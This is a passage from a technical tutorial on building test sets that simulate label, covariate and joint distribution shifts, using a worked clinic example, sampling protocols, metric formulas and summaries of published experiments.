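Suppose the clinic has a pool of 10,000 labelled people with the same proportions as the source. Of the 1,000 ill people, 800 cough, and of the 9,000 well people, 1,800 cough. To imitate the outbreak, in which half of all patients are ill, the tester keeps all 1,000 ill people and a random 1,000 of the well ones. About 200 of those well people will cough, the same 20% rate as in the pool. The new test set has 2,000 cases and leaves out the other 8,000, so the scores are less certain.

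The proof that this gives label shift is short. Let a(y) be the probability of keeping a case of class y, which is 1 for the ill and 1/9 for the well, and let Z be the share of the whole pool that the tester keeps. Then

Q(x,y) = a(y) P(x,y) / Z

Q(y) = a(y) P(y) / Z

Dividing the first line by the second cancels a(y) and Z and leaves Q(x|y) = P(x|y). This holds whatever X contains, including variables that nobody recorded. A single sample will still differ slightly from P(x|y) by chance. For example, the cough rate among the 1,000 well people will usually be within 2 or 3 percentage points of 20%.

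The proof requires that a(y) depend only on the label. If the tester keeps the first 1,000 well people on file, and they all visited during hay fever season, too many of them will cough and the result will be a joint shift. Sampling also can't supply cases the pool lacks, such as those of a missing class. Within these limits, Zha and colleagues are right that biased sampling is enough to produce label shift.

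If no case is repeated, the size of the test set is limited to the smallest value of N(y)/Q(y) over the classes, where N(y) is the number of cases of class y in the pool. For a target with 90% ill people, that is 1,000/0.9, or 1,111 cases. Sampling with replacement removes the limit, but a set of 10,000 would contain each ill person nine times on average. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, split the data into training, validation and test sets before sampling with replacement, which keeps copies of one case from landing in both the training and test sets.

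### Choosing the proportions

With two classes the tester has one number to choose, and with ten classes there are nine. These are the main protocols, where k is the number of classes:

| Protocol | Recipe | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Knock-out | Remove a fraction δ of one class, so that its share falls from p to p(1 − δ)/(1 − δp) | One class may become rare, or a shift detector needs testing on small changes |
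| Tweak-one | Give one class the share ρ and every other class (1 − ρ)/(k − 1) | One class may surge |
| Dirichlet | Draw all the shares at random, with a parameter α that sets how uneven they are | Nobody knows which classes will change, and the severity should be adjustable |
| Artificial prevalence | Move the share of one class through a grid, such as 5%, 10% and so on up to 95% | There are two classes and the future prevalence is unknown |
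| Uniform | Draw the shares so that all possible proportions are equally likely | The same, with many classes |
| Shuffled long tail | Train on very uneven classes, then reassign the same class sizes at random for the test | Both the training data and the deployment are badly imbalanced |
| Fixed distance | Give each class a random weight, then scale the weights until the shift reaches a set size | Several datasets need shifts of comparable size |

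Lipton and colleagues defined the first three. With ten equal classes, knocking out half of one class lowers its share from 10% to 5.3%. Lipton and colleagues removed the cases from the training and validation sets, which makes the class more common in the target than in the source. A tester whose model is already trained would remove them from the test set instead, which makes the class rarer in the target. Tweak-one gives the other nine classes equal shares, 5.6% each when ρ = 0.5, so their relative sizes change if they were unequal in the source. To keep their relative sizes the same, the tester should shrink all nine by a common factor.

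Under the Dirichlet protocol with ten classes, each class has an average share of 10% for every α. What α controls is the spread around that average, which has a standard deviation of 21 points at α = 0.1, 9 points at α = 1 and 3 points at α = 10. Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, print one example draw for each of several values:

| α | Shares in one draw of ten classes |
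|---|---|
| 0.1 | Largest 44.3%, several at zero |
| 0.5 | Largest 69.3% |
| 1 | Largest 46.4% |
| 3 | Largest 20.3% |
| 10 | All between 5.8% and 13.0% |

A smaller α gives more uneven class shares on average, but here the largest class has a bigger share in the draw at 0.5 than in the draw at 0.1. Because draws vary in this way, a single draw is a poor test. Lipton and colleagues made 20 draws for each α in their experiments on small photographs.

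The artificial prevalence protocol comes from *Counting Positives Accurately Despite Inaccurate Classification* (Forman, 2005), a paper on quantification, the task of estimating what share of an unlabelled batch belongs to each class. The obvious method is to classify every case and count. At the clinic, counting the people who cough gives an estimate of 26% when 10% are ill, 50% when 50% are ill and 74% when 90% are ill. Testing only at 50% would not reveal the method's error. Each batch also yields only one estimate, so a fair test needs many batches. Forman randomly removed positive or negative cases from the test data of 21 text-classification tasks to get every prevalence from 5% to 95% in steps of 5, and varied the training proportions separately. Later versions often run from 0% to 100%, as in the 11-point grid that *QuaPy* (2021), a software library for quantification, gives as an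 example.

Grids become too large when there are many classes, as *Kernel Density Estimation for Multiclass Quantification* (2024) points out. In steps of 10%, there are 11 possible sets of proportions for two classes, 66 for three, 92,378 for ten and about 348 million for 28. Researchers therefore draw proportions at random. *Regularization-Based Methods for Ordinal Quantification* (2023) uses the Kraemer algorithm, which makes every set of proportions equally likely. For k classes, it cuts a line of length 1 at k − 1 random points and uses the lengths of the pieces as the shares. With three classes, cuts at 0.15 and 0.62 give shares of 15%, 47% and 38%. Drawing k random numbers and dividing each by their sum would instead favour even proportions. The tester then draws a sample of fixed size with the chosen shares. *An Overview of LeQua 2024* (Esuli, Moreo and colleagues, 2024) describes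 a quantification contest that made 5,000 test samples this way, each with 1,000 Amazon reviews from 28 product categories.

Uniform sampling is the same as the Dirichlet protocol with α = 1, and it rarely lets one class dominate when there are many classes. The chance that one class makes up more than half of a sample is k/2^(k−1) for k classes, which is 75% for three classes, 2% for ten and about one in five million for 28. Tweak-one or a much smaller α would better simulate a surge in one of 28 classes.

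The last two rows of the protocol table come from recent papers. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) trains on classes whose sizes fall by a constant factor from each class to the next, then shuffles those sizes for the test, so the rarest class in training can become the most common. *TAFFY* (2026), which presents a pretrained model for tabular data, sets the size of each shift at 0.1 in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. When the label is a number, such as a price, the paper cuts it into ten bins and treats each bin as a class. A fixed divergence makes datasets comparable but is hard to picture. At the clinic, a divergence of 0.1 could mean that prevalence rises from 10% to about 26% or falls to 0.1%, so a tester should report the proportions too.

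### Implausible proportions

Critics object that these protocols produce class proportions that hardly ever occur, according to *Tweet Sentiment Quantification* (Moreo and Sebastiani, 2020). Forman conceded that in many uses the prevalence never covers the whole range. The objection matters most when a tester averages over the grid. Ten of Forman's 19 grid points have at least 50% positives, so for a clinic where illness never exceeds 20%, most of the average would come from prevalences that never occur there.

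The alternative is to split dated data into periods and keep each period's actual class proportions. González and colleagues list three drawbacks: there are often too few periods for firm conclusions, suitable datasets are rare and expensive to create, and the proportions sometimes barely change. P(X|Y) may also change between periods, so the tester no longer knows that the shift is label shift.

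LeQua 2024 had this problem in a task on star ratings. Each sample contained 200 reviews of a single product, because there was too little data to draw samples with artificial class proportions without repeating many reviews. Esuli and colleagues classify the task as label shift. But the inputs within each class changed as well, because one-star reviews of a kettle, for example, are not a random selection of all one-star reviews.

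For two classes, a reasonable compromise is to keep the grid, report the result at each prevalence, and average only over the range that is plausible given a labelled sample from the deployment.

### Which scores move

Because a classifier's predictions depend only on the inputs, label shift leaves their distribution within each class unchanged, which Lipton and colleagues prove as a lemma. Recall (the share of ill people whom the classifier labels ill) therefore stays fixed, and so does the false-positive rate (the share of well people whom it labels ill). Write r for recall, f for the false-positive rate and π for the prevalence. Then

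accuracy = πr + (1 − π)(1 − f)

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Precision is the share of people classified as ill who are ill. Both formulas contain π, so both scores can change with it. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy within each class, and F1 is a common summary of precision and recall. The scores below are for the earlier example, where the classifier is correct for 80% of the ill and 95% of the well.

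| Prevalence | Recall | False-positive rate | Balanced accuracy | Accuracy | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 5% | 87.5% | 94.9% | 13.9% | 0.24 |
| 10% | 80% | 5% | 87.5% | 93.5% | 64.0% | 0.71 |
| 50% | 80% | 5% | 87.5% | 87.5% | 94.1% | 0.86 |
| 90% | 80% | 5% | 87.5% | 81.5% | 99.3% | 0.89 |

As the illness spreads, accuracy falls and precision rises, so someone reading only the accuracy column would conclude that the classifier was getting worse, while someone reading only the precision column would conclude the opposite.

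The area under the ROC curve also stays fixed. It is the chance that a random ill person gets a higher score than a random well person. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) gives the positive likelihood ratio r/f and Youden's index r − f as other scores that can be compared across datasets with different prevalence.

A model is calibrated if, among the people to whom it gives a 30% risk, 30% are ill. Label shift breaks this calibration. A model calibrated at the clinic gives people who cough a 30.8% risk, but in the outbreak 80% of them are ill. A tester who knows the new prevalence can correct the risk by multiplying the odds of illness by the importance weight of the ill divided by that of the well. Those weights are 0.5/0.1 = 5 for the ill and 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 for the well, so the odds rise ninefold, from 4:9 to 4:1, which is a risk of 80%.

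In *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, Godau and colleagues (2023) subsampled 30 medical imaging tasks to make one class up to ten times as common as the other, and found the same pattern. Accuracy, F1 and the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) changed and calibration error grew, while balanced accuracy and the area under the ROC curve stayed the same. In their worked example, with a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10%, the MCC falls from 0.70 to 0.56 when prevalence falls from 50% to 10%.

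Accuracy under label shift can't fall below the classifier's accuracy on its worst class, as Zhang, Batista and Kanhere note, and it hardly moves if the classifier is about equally good on every class. A recent test suite illustrates this. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*, surveyed 26 papers on choosing which test cases to label and found that none had used label shift, so they included it among their five kinds of shift:

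| Data | Proportions in the shifted cases | Original accuracy | Accuracy after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 34% zeros, 2% each for 7, 8 and 9 | 98.68% | 98.97% |
| Film reviews | 80% positive | 87.57% | 88.02% |
| Android apps | 80% malware | 99.23% | 97.84% |

The shifted cases made up only half of each test set, which diluted the effect. For the Android apps, the shifted half alone must have scored about 96.5%. The film-review test set was originally half positive, so the final mixture had about 65% positive reviews instead of 80%.

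*Beyond the Loss Curve* (2026) calls label shift "benign" on similar grounds. Shifting the class proportions by a divergence of up to 0.29 changed accuracy by less than 0.3 points on average, while noise in the inputs caused a severe drop. But the paper changed the proportions in the training data and kept the test set balanced, so the result shows how well a model learns from uneven classes. It doesn't show what happens to a trained model's precision or calibration when prevalence changes after deployment.

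For a fixed classifier, the formulas give accuracy and precision at every prevalence from the recall and false-positive rate on the original test. The tester can estimate these two rates from all 10,000 cases instead of 2,000. The sampled test set is therefore needed mainly for methods that use the whole batch, such as shift detectors, quantifiers and models that adapt to unlabelled data.

### Black box shift estimation

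Lipton and colleagues devised their protocols to test a method of this sort. Black box shift estimation works out the target's class proportions from a classifier's predictions on unlabelled target cases. It has four steps:

1. On labelled source data that the classifier did not train on, record how often each prediction occurs together with each true class. These shares form the confusion matrix C.
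2. Run the classifier on the target and record the share of each prediction. These shares form the vector μ.
3. Solve C w = μ. The solution w contains the importance weight of each class, Q(y)/P(y).
4. Multiply each weight by the class's share in the source to get its share in the target.

At the clinic, where half of the target patients cough, the equations are

0.08 w(ill) + 0.18 w(well) = 0.50

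0.02 w(ill) + 0.72 w(well) = 0.50

The solution is w(ill) = 5 and w(well) = 0.56, so the estimated prevalence is 5 × 0.10 = 50%, the true prevalence in the outbreak. With two classes, this is the same as Forman's "adjusted count", which subtracts the false-positive rate from the share of positive predictions and divides the result by recall minus the false-positive rate. Here that gives (0.50 − 0.20)/(0.80 − 0.20) = 0.50. Lipton and colleagues learned after submitting their paper that epidemiologists had used the idea in 1966. Their contributions include error bounds and tests on images.

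The classifier can be inaccurate, biased or uncalibrated, since C records its mistakes. The method needs P(X|Y) to stay fixed, every class in the target to occur in the source, and C to be invertible. C isn't invertible if the classifier can't tell two classes apart at all. The error bound grows as C gets closer to being non-invertible and as the shift gets larger, and it shrinks with more data.

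On handwritten digits with half of the fives removed, a test based on the classifier's predictions detected the shift more reliably than a standard test on the images themselves, and more training of the classifier improved detection further. Under Dirichlet shifts, as the data grew, the method's weight estimates improved faster than those of kernel mean matching, an earlier method that could not run on more than about 8,000 cases. Lipton and colleagues also retrained classifiers with the estimated weights, which improved predictions on the target. On very small datasets, though, the method did worse than the baseline, because it uses half the data to train the classifier and half to estimate C.

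Zhang, Batista and Kanhere report that an older algorithm by Saerens and colleagues now outperforms it if the classifier is first carefully calibrated. The older algorithm alternates between updating the class proportions and updating each case's probabilities.

All of these results come from test sets built to keep P(X|Y) fixed, so none of the sampling protocols can show how badly black box shift estimation fails when P(X|Y) changes. In the clinic's covariate-shift and joint-shift targets, half the patients also cough, so the method would again estimate a prevalence of 50%, when the true figures are 16.7% and 30%. Lipton and colleagues suggest checking the assumption by reweighting the source inputs by w and seeing whether they then match the target's inputs. With a single symptom, they match in all three cases, so the check is useful only when the inputs are richer.

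### When the classes themselves change a little

A change in how common a disease is, the standard example of label shift, usually also changes the inputs within each class. Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023) point out in *RLSbench* that during the COVID-19 epidemic, the share of positive cases changed along with treatment, the age of the people infected and the virus itself. Their benchmark covers "relaxed label shift", in which the class proportions can change in any way and P(X|Y) changes by a limited amount. Under the strict definitions used here, this is a joint shift.

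Garg and colleagues started with 14 datasets of images, text and tables that contained natural differences, such as tumour slides from different hospitals, satellite images from different regions and years, and a later replication of a well-known photo collection. These gave 56 pairs of source and target, most with little change in class proportions. They then sampled each target by class, drawing the class proportions from a Dirichlet distribution at four levels of severity (α = 10, 3, 1 and 0.5), and also kept the original proportions as a fifth setting. With two random seeds for each of the five settings, this made 560 pairs. They left the source proportions unchanged because developers can choose their training data but have little control over deployment data.

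As the formula is printed, RLSbench multiplies α by each class's original share, so its α values are not comparable with those of Lipton and colleagues. With ten equal classes, α = 10 in RLSbench is equivalent to α = 1 in the earlier protocol.

The benchmark tested 13 domain adaptation methods, which use unlabelled target cases to adjust a model to the target. When the class proportions changed little or not at all, the methods often beat a model trained only on the source. At α = 1 and 0.5 they got worse, and under the most severe shift every popular method except Noisy Student did worse than the source-only model. Methods designed to handle changes in class proportions often did too.

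Label shift causes a problem for methods that train a network until its internal features have the same distribution in the source and the target. If 50% of source cases and 90% of target cases are ill, the distributions can match only if the network gives some ill target cases the features of well ones.

Garg and colleagues combined two known corrections. During training, they balanced the classes in the source data, and balanced the target data using the model's predictions as labels. Afterwards they estimated the target's class proportions and reweighted the model's outputs to match. The combination often raised accuracy by 2 to 10 points under large shifts, and lowered it by less than half a point when the proportions hadn't changed. The correction helped even though the estimators in the second step assume that P(X|Y) is fixed, which was false in these data. When the shift was small,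 however, reweighting slightly hurt three of the methods, including Noisy Student.

No method was best throughout. For text, the best overall was a model trained only on source data, with its outputs reweighted and without domain adaptation. Choosing when to stop training by using labelled target data, which a real deployment wouldn't have, changed results by about 2 points on images and 8 on tables. An adaptation method can therefore look several points better than it is if it is tuned using the labels of the shifted test set.

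## Making a covariate shift by selecting or altering inputs

To simulate a covariate shift, the tester can again sample the labelled pool with unequal probabilities, this time based on the inputs instead of the labels. The clinic's pool of 10,000 has 2,600 people who cough, of whom 800 are ill, and 7,400 who don't, of whom 200 are ill. To imitate the new service for people with coughs, the tester keeps all 2,600 who cough and a random 2,600 of the others, about 70 of whom will be ill. In the resulting test set of 5,200 cases, the prevalence is 870/5,200 = 16.7% and the classifier's accuracy is (800 + 2,530)/5,200 = 64%, as in the clinic's covariate-shift target.

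Zadrozny (2004), in *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias*, explains why this works. Let S be 1 if the tester keeps a case and 0 otherwise. If the chance of keeping a case depends on X alone, then P(S=1|x,y) = P(S=1|x), and Bayes' rule gives

P(y|x, S=1) = P(S=1|x,y) P(y|x) / P(S=1|x) = P(y|x)

The tester can use any selection rule, however complicated, that depends only on X. Such a rule keeps the same fraction of every class at any given input, so the mix of classes at that input doesn't change.

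Because the selection rule ignores the labels, the tester can apply it to unlabelled cases and then label only the selected ones. To sample for label shift, the tester has to know each case's class first.

The tester can also keep all 10,000 cases and weight them. People who cough get the importance weight 0.50/0.26 = 1.92 and the others 0.50/0.74 = 0.68, and the weighted accuracy is again 64%. Unequal weights make the estimate somewhat less precise. Zadrozny used weights for the opposite purpose, to undo a selection. In data on donors to a charity, she kept 30% of the people with lower incomes and 90% of those with higher incomes. Richer people gave more, so the average donation in the selected samples was consistently too high. Weighting each person by the inverse of their chance of selection brought the average over 1,000 samples back to the true $15.62.

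### Choosing which inputs to favour

The simplest scheme favours some values of one feature. Huang, Smola and colleagues used it in *Correcting Sample Selection Bias by Unlabeled Data* on 699 breast cancer cases, each described by nine features scored from 0 to 9. They kept a case with probability 0.8 if the chosen feature was above 5 and 0.2 otherwise, and repeated the experiment for each feature. As in many such experiments, they biased the training data, not the test data. This also makes a covariate shift, but the importance weights are the inverse of those for a biased test set. The favoured cases are too common in the source, so they need a quarter of the weight of the others.

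The experiments tested kernel mean matching, a method that weights the training cases so that their average matches that of the test cases in a space of many derived features. It needs neither test labels nor the selection probabilities. In these experiments it consistently beat an unweighted classifier and did at least as well as weighting by the true selection probabilities.

A selection rule can also use all the features together. On the same data, Huang and colleagues kept cases with a probability that fell with distance from the average case. On other datasets they used the first principal component, the direction in which the inputs vary most. They projected the training cases onto this direction and selected them with probabilities that followed a bell curve centred between the lowest case and the average, so cases near the low end were over-represented.

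The effect varied a lot between datasets. In a computer activity dataset, selection kept 1,462 of 4,000 training cases, and the unweighted model's squared error on the test data was about ten times that of always guessing the average. Kernel mean matching reduced this to 1.9 times, which is still worse than guessing the average. In a credit dataset, selection kept 214 of 400 cases, and weighting only reduced the error rate from 28.3% to 28.0%, possibly because the direction in which the inputs varied most mattered little to the model.

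Liu and Ziebart (2017), in *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views*, give a version of the recipe that produces many different shifts from one dataset:

1. Split the data into a source part and a target part according to one feature.
2. Find the principal components of each part.
3. Pick a component at random and draw two random numbers, a and b.
4. Weight each case by a bell curve along that component. Its centre is the lowest value plus 1/a of the range, and its width is 1/b of the component's standard deviation.
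5. Draw the test cases from the target part in proportion to these weights, and do the same for the training cases in the source part.

With a = 4 and b = 2, the curve is centred a quarter of the way up the range and is half as wide as the data. Liu and Ziebart ran the procedure 30 times on each of four datasets, drawing 100 training and 100 test cases each time. The first step can make the shift much harsher than you would expect from the bell curves. If all the low values of a feature go to one part and all the high values to the other, the source and target share no values of that feature, and no weighting of the source can make it resemble the target.

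### Exponential tilting

Exponential tilting avoids that problem by giving every case some chance of selection. The tester draws each case with a probability proportional to exp(βx), where β sets the direction and strength of the shift. At the clinic, if x is 1 for a cough and 0 otherwise, β = 1.05 makes people who cough about 2.9 times as likely to be drawn as people who don't, which raises their share from 26% to 50%. If x follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, tilting moves its mean by βσ² and leaves its spread unchanged.

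Since β depends on the units of x, it helps to rescale each input to a standard deviation of 1. Then β = 1 moves the mean by one standard deviation. This is a strong shift, because a case two standard deviations above the old mean is e⁴, or about 55, times as likely to be drawn as a case two standard deviations below it. With β = 3, half the target would lie more than three standard deviations above the old mean, but a pool of 1,000 normally distributed cases has only one or two cases in that range.

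Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, used tilting on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections. The five inputs include the sound's frequency and the thickness of a layer of air on the wing. In each of 5,000 trials, they fitted a model on a quarter of the data, measured its errors on another quarter, and kept half for testing. They made a shifted test set by drawing from the test half with replacement, with the tilt set by β = (−1, 0, 0, 0, 1). The draw favoured low frequencies and thick layers and did not use the other three inputs.

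The experiment tested conformal prediction, which puts a range around each prediction so that the range contains the true value in, say, 90% of cases. In this version, the range extends the same distance on both sides of every prediction, and that distance is set using the errors on the second quarter of the data. The range contained the true value for 90.2% of the ordinary test cases but only 82.2% of the shifted ones. The noise level is harder to predict for some inputs than for others, so a range that is wide enough on average is too narrow when difficult inputs become more common. Weighting the measured errors by exp(βx) raised the share for the shifted cases to 90.8%, although results varied more from trial to trial.

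This example became a standard test. *Feedback-Enhanced Online Multiple Testing with Applications to Conformal Selection* (2025) reversed and strengthened the tilt, with β = (2, 0, 0, 0, −3), to test methods that select the loudest cases while limiting the share of false discoveries. Three of the four unweighted methods exceeded the limit. *A Two-Sample Conditional Distribution Test Using Conformal Prediction and Weighted Rank Sum* (2020) used the tilted data to check a test for changes in P(Y|X), since any change reported there must be a false alarm.

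*Robust Validation* (2020) tilted nine datasets along their first principal component, on the argument that future data may well shift in the direction in which past data vary most. Even small tilts often left conformal ranges with too little coverage, sometimes far too little. The argument is reasonable when nothing is known about the deployment, but unlabelled inputs from the deployment are a better guide to the direction if the tester has them.

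### Clusters and subgroups

For a harsher shift, the tester can group the inputs into clusters, train on one and test on others. Medical labels exist only for patients whom a doctor chose to examine. To imitate this problem, Mittal, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Planning Framework for Adaptive Labeling*, divided records from US intensive care units into 51 clusters of similar patients. The first 100 labelled patients all came from one cluster, while the 285 evaluation patients came from all 51. The task was to choose which further patients to label to measure a model's performance accurately.

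In a second set of experiments, Mittal and colleagues made the severity of the shift adjustable. They formed 50 clusters, took 250 training cases from the largest, and ranked the others by their distance from it. The test cases came from the 5th, 10th and so on up to the 30th cluster in this ranking. They also used a milder scheme in which the chance of selection rises smoothly along a random direction, with a parameter k that runs from 0 (no shift) to 16. Most of the methods they tested for estimating a model's uncertainty were stable on data like the training set but often did much worse on the shifted data. The settings that worked best on the training cluster weren't always best elsewhere, so a developer who tunes a model on source data alone can choose poor settings.

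The clusters depend only on X, so the proof still applies and P(Y|X) is the same throughout the pool. But training data from one cluster provides no evidence about P(Y|X) in the others. A good score on the other clusters means that what the model learned happens to extend to new kinds of patients, and reweighting the training data can't help if the score is poor.

Changing the mix of subgroups usually produces a milder shift, because every group remains in both datasets. Zadrozny took census data on adults and made people under 30 nine times as likely as older people to enter the training set, then tested on the original mix. If a model is already trained, the tester can estimate its accuracy on a new mix by measuring accuracy in each group and averaging the results, weighting each group by its new share. This assumes that the mix of people within each group stays the same and that the group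 is one of the model's inputs.

### Why performance falls when P(Y|X) stays the same

As Storkey argued, a model that had learned P(Y|X) perfectly would still give the correct probabilities after a covariate shift, because the risk of illness at each input is unchanged. Its accuracy can still fall. At the clinic, the risk is below 50% with or without a cough, so the most accurate rule is to label everyone healthy, which is right for 90% of people in the source and 83.3% in the target. This 6.7-point drop is due to a harder mix of patients. To find out how much of a drop a better model could avoid, the tester can train a second model on target data and compare the two on the target.

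A new mix of inputs can also expose a real model's own mistakes, which may arise because the model is too simple. Huang and colleagues borrowed an example from Shimodaira in which the label follows the curve y = −x + x³, plus noise, in both source and target. The source inputs are centred on 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the target inputs on 0 with a standard deviation of 0.3. The best straight line through the source has a slope of +0.5, because most of the source's variation lies where the curve turns upwards, while the best line through the target has a slope of −0.73. A line fitted to the source therefore predicts that y rises with x, although it falls in most of the target.

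The effect of a covariate shift also depends on the learning method. Zadrozny calls a method "local" if, given enough data, its result depends only on P(Y|X), and "global" if it also depends on P(X). In her census experiment, logistic regression (which she classes as local) trained on biased data caught up with the same method trained on unbiased data as the training set grew, but a support vector machine (global) did not. The error of naive Bayes, which treats the inputs as independent within each class, even rose with more biased data. Decision trees did well although she had classed them as global, which she could explain only tentatively. The straight line suggests that even a method that estimates P(Y|X) directly is safe only if it is flexible enough to represent P(Y|X).

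A model may also be flexible enough to represent the true boundary between classes but have too little data to learn it. Liu and Ziebart drew 50 training cases and 100 test cases from overlapping regions with the same true boundary, and flipped 10% of the labels. None of the four methods they tried recovered the boundary. Where training cases were few, logistic regression made some confident but wrong predictions, while a method designed to make cautious predictions there gave probabilities near 50%.

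Zadrozny points out that evaluation is always "global", because a test score averages over the whole distribution of inputs. She concludes that correcting for selection matters more in evaluation than in training.

### Selecting on something the model doesn't see

The proof fails if the selection depends on the label in some way that the inputs don't account for. This is easy to do by accident. Suppose the clinic's records also show who has a fever, but the model sees only the cough. Among the ill, 75% have a fever, and among the well, 10% do, whether or not they cough. A tester who wants to simulate a clinic with more feverish patients keeps everyone with a fever and one in ten of the others:

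| | In the pool | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Ill, coughing, fever | 600 | 600 |
| Ill, coughing, no fever | 200 | 20 |
| Ill, not coughing, fever | 150 | 150 |
| Ill, not coughing, no fever | 50 | 5 |
| Well, coughing, fever | 180 | 180 |
| Well, coughing, no fever | 1,620 | 162 |
| Well, not coughing, fever | 720 | 720 |
| Well, not coughing, no fever | 6,480 | 648 |
| Total | 10,000 | 2,485 |

For a model that sees both symptoms, this is covariate shift. The share of people with a cough and a fever who are ill is 76.9% both before and after the selection. For a model that sees only the cough, P(Y|X) has changed, because the share of people with a cough who are ill has risen from 30.8% to 64.4%.

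This makes the score misleading. In the new test set, 38.7% of people cough and the cough rule is 80% accurate. Under a true covariate shift to the same share of people coughing, its accuracy would be 71.5%. The tester has made a label shift instead, because cough and fever are unrelated within each class in this example, which leaves the cough rates among the ill and the well unchanged. If the two symptoms were related within the classes, the result would normally be a joint shift.

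Huang and colleagues describe a real case of this kind. Women who attend breast screening tend to be older than the general population, which changes P(X). Many have also had a recent test, so few of them have cancer, which changes P(Y|X) if screening history isn't among the model's inputs. Zadrozny's remedy is to give the model every variable that affects selection, even one with no effect on the outcome. In a study of side effects, for example, the inputs would include everything the doctors considered when they decided whom to treat.

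Favouring the cases that the model gets wrong is a popular way to choose test cases, but it changes how the label depends on the inputs, so the result is not a pure covariate shift. At the clinic, the people with a cough whom the model gets wrong are all well. If the tester keeps every error and a third of the correct answers, the share of coughers who are ill drops from 30.8% to about 13%. Favouring the cases on which the model is unsure avoids this problem, because the model's confidence depends only on the inputs.

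Keeping only the cases on which annotators agree can change how often the same input receives each label. Suppose four in five annotators would call a certain comment offensive, and three of them label each copy of it independently. All three say "offensive" for 51.2% of the copies and "not offensive" for 0.8%. Among the copies with unanimous labels, 98.5% are therefore labeled offensive instead of 80%.

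A practical safeguard is to compute the selection probabilities with a program that receives only the model's input columns. When that isn't possible because the cases come from a particular ward or doctor's referrals, the tester should use the domain classifiers described earlier to check whether the distribution of labels given inputs has changed.

### Altering the inputs and keeping the labels

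Selection can only use inputs that the pool already contains, so if the pool has no blurred photographs, the tester has to blur some. Altering inputs discards none of them, and the tester can compare the model's answer on each altered input with its answer on the original. ImageNet-C, a benchmark from 2019, applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, to photographs at five levels of severity.

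Zhang and colleagues included altered inputs in their test suite. As with their label shifts, the shifted cases made up only half of each test set. The last column estimates the accuracy on the altered half, assuming that the other half scored the same as the original test set:

| Data | Alteration | Original accuracy | Mixed test set | Altered half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Corruption | 98.68% | 92.07% | about 85% |
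| Film reviews | Corruption | 87.57% | 74.99% | about 62% |
| Handwritten digits | Adversarial | 98.68% | 50.06% | about 1% |
| Android apps | Adversarial | 99.23% | 57.28% | about 15% |

They also corrupted road images for a model that predicts steering angles. Its score fell from 98.41% to 97.19%. The score is 100% minus the typical error, so this small drop means the error rose by more than three quarters, from 1.59% to 2.81%.

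The adversarial rows measure something different from the corruption rows, because an adversarial change targets a model's weaknesses. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021) notes that engineering guidelines treat natural disturbances as safety hazards and adversarial ones as security hazards. An accuracy of 1% shows what an attacker could achieve, but it doesn't predict the model's accuracy on images from a new camera or images taken in the rain.

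Zhang and colleagues class all of these as covariate shift, along with some existing datasets, such as customer reviews used to test a model trained on film reviews. But P(Y|X) may not stay fixed when the test set is an existing dataset. For example, "unpredictable" is praise in a review of a film's plot but a complaint in a review of a washing machine.

An alteration must also leave P(Y|X) unchanged to produce a covariate shift. Rotating a handwritten 6 by a few degrees leaves it a 6, but turning it upside down produces an image that people labeling the source data would call a 9. If the tester keeps the label 6, P(Y|X) has changed, and a model that reasonably answers 9 is scored as wrong.

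An alteration that destroys information can change P(Y|X) even when every label remains true. Suppose half of the clinic's coughing patients, ill and well alike, take a medicine that stops the cough but doesn't change their diagnosis. Of the people who don't cough, 6.9% are now ill, up from 2.7%, because the group now includes 0.02 + 0.04 = 0.06 of the population who are ill and 0.72 + 0.09 = 0.81 who are well. The cough rate within each class has also halved, so this is a joint shift. Blurring a scan until a tumour disappears has the same effect, because the patient still has cancer but the image now looks like a healthy person's.

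Mild blur usually leaves the right label obvious in clear photographs of everyday objects. But altered images may lie outside the source's support, where the tester can't estimate P(Y|X) from the source data and has to rely on human judgement instead. To check the labels, the tester can give annotators a sample of altered images without the original labels. If they recover the labels about as often as they do for unaltered images, it is reasonable to call the change a covariate shift. If they recover them less often, part of the model's drop in performance comes from lost information or wrong labels, and the tester should reduce the severity of the alteration or describe the result as a joint shift.

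## Joint shifts made by sampling and relabelling, and where these run out

Zha and colleagues say that biased sampling is enough to create a label shift or a covariate shift, but that joint shifts typically require learning-based methods, which work out how to produce the data by optimising an objective. They give no argument for the claim about joint shifts and only cite two reviews from 2021, *A Brief Review of Domain Adaptation* and *Domain Adaptation for Medical Image Analysis*.

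A joint shift can be very hard to adapt to but easy to simulate, because domain adaptation is often done without target labels, while a tester who builds a test set has labels. Simulating the clinic's joint shift requires only the existing pool and a random number generator.

### Acceptance sampling

Suppose the tester knows the probability of each input-label pair in the pool, P(x,y), and the probability it should have in the target, Q(x,y). The importance weight of a case is then w(x,y) = Q(x,y)/P(x,y). The tester keeps each case in the pool with probability w(x,y)/M, where M is the largest weight.

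To see that this works, take the chance that a random case from the pool is (x,y) and that the tester keeps it:

P(x,y) × Q(x,y) / (M P(x,y)) = Q(x,y) / M

Adding up Q(x,y)/M over all combinations of x and y gives 1/M, the share of the pool the tester keeps. Dividing by that share leaves Q(x,y), so the kept cases follow the target distribution, apart from chance variation.

Nothing in the proof requires either conditional to stay fixed. The weight depends only on the label in a label shift and only on the input in a covariate shift. In a joint shift it can depend on both. For the clinic's joint-shift target, where half the patients cough and 30% are ill, the largest weight is 6:

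| | In the pool | Share wanted | Weight | Chance of keeping | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill, coughing | 800 | 18% | 2.25 | 37.5% | 300 |
| Ill, not coughing | 200 | 12% | 6 | 100% | 200 |
| Well, coughing | 1,800 | 32% | 1.78 | 29.6% | 533 |
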